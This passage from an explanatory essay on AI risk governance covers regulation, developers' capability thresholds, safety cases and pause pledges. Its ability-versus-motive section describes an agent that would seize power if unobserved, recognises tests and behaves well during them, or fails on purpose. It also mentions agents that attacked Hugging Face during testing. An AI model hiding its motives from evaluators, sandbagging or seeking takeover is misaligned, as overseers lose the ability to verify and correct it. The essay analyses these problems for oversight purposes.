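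Current laws require much less. The paper notes that the European Union's AI Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" and requires a way to deactivate certain systems safely, but doesn't directly address human extinction. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 comes closer to reversing the burden of proof. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risk of losing control of their most advanced models and to judge the risks acceptable before release, but they make that judgement themselves. SB 53, a law California passed in 2025 after the veto of SB 1047, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but not to prove that the risks are small.

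### When a developer can't rule it out

Some companies have voluntarily accepted a limited burden of proof. They set a threshold for a dangerous capability, and if they can't show that a model is below it, they add safeguards as though the model had reached it.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, the third level in its safety policy, to Claude Opus 4. The company hadn't established that the model could give dangerous help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had done for earlier models. Anthropic still released the model, with tighter security and stronger safeguards against misuse.

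Greenblatt pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 security requirement about a week before the announcement. The protections no longer had to stop theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't sure it was, because the company hadn't explained the phrase or said how many employees could get such access.

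He welcomed the protections but objected to weakening the standard at the last minute. His complaint applies to any burden of proof that a company sets for itself. If the company can change what counts as meeting that burden, outsiders can't tell whether it passed because its system is safer or because the test became easier.

In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level, and said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Waiting for a definite finding would have delayed the controls by several weeks.

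These decisions are real examples of acting on "we can't rule it out", but they were about a model's capabilities, whereas instrumental convergence is about what it would try to do.

### Ability and motive

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a new cashier could open its safe. It can give him tools and a large reward for succeeding. If he tries hard all week and fails, he probably can't do it. It is much harder to find out whether he would rob the bank if he were certain to get away with it, because he knows the bank is watching, and a thief waiting for a safer chance would leave the safe alone just as an honest cashier would.

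Testing an AI system raises the same difficulty. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent can break into a certain kind of computer, and that an agent with this ability would succeed in 80 per cent of independent attempts. If the agent fails all five of its attempts, the probability that it has the ability falls to about 0.03 per cent, because an agent with the ability would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing all five.

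Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent would seize power if it could get away with it, and that an agent with this motive would give itself away in only 1 per cent of tests. After five clean tests, the probability that the agent has the motive is still about 49 per cent. If an agent with the motive would recognise every test and behave well in it, we could run a million tests and learn nothing about whether this agent has the motive.

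A failed attempt doesn't always show that an agent lacks an ability. The testers may not have given it the right tools or instructions, or it may have failed on purpose. Someone may also improve the agent after the test. Testers can address these problems, for example by training the agent on similar tasks and leaving a margin for later improvements. It is much harder to convince a suspicious agent that it could really take over.

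Researchers might eventually be able to identify an agent's motives by examining its internal workings, and would then rely less on its behaviour. They would still have to show that the motives they had found would guide the agent in a situation it had never faced.

For now, a developer's best evidence that an agent won't take over may be that it lacks the ability to. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so the developer can make it without settling the debate about instrumental convergence. But the argument gets weaker as agents become more capable.

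### Safety cases and the option of stopping

A developer can set out its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers already write safety cases for facilities and systems such as nuclear plants and railways. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make safety cases before continuing to train the most advanced models.

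For the coffee agent, the developer might argue that the switch is in a locked room and the agent can't open the door. If the agent later learns to pick locks, the developer could try to show that a guard would stop it. If it could also get past the guard, the developer would have to argue that it has no motive to. Each argument is harder to test than the one before, and the last again requires ruling out a motive, which is difficult.

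A safety case written just before release comes too late if an agent can cause harm while it is still in training, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during their tests. But nobody can test the finished model before training, so the developer would have to argue from earlier models and the strength of its containment, and pause training at agreed points to check whether the argument still held.

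A safety case also needs a consequence if it fails. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is reasonable. If a careful company stops while a careless one carries on, the careless one may get to a dangerous system first, and the pause may have made nobody safer. But under the new policy, Anthropic could carry on in a close race even if it failed to show that its safeguards were adequate. The people exposed to the risk might get a fuller account of it, but they would lose the protection that the old pledge promised. A law that applied to all the competitors would weaken the argument for this exception, because no company would fall behind by stopping.
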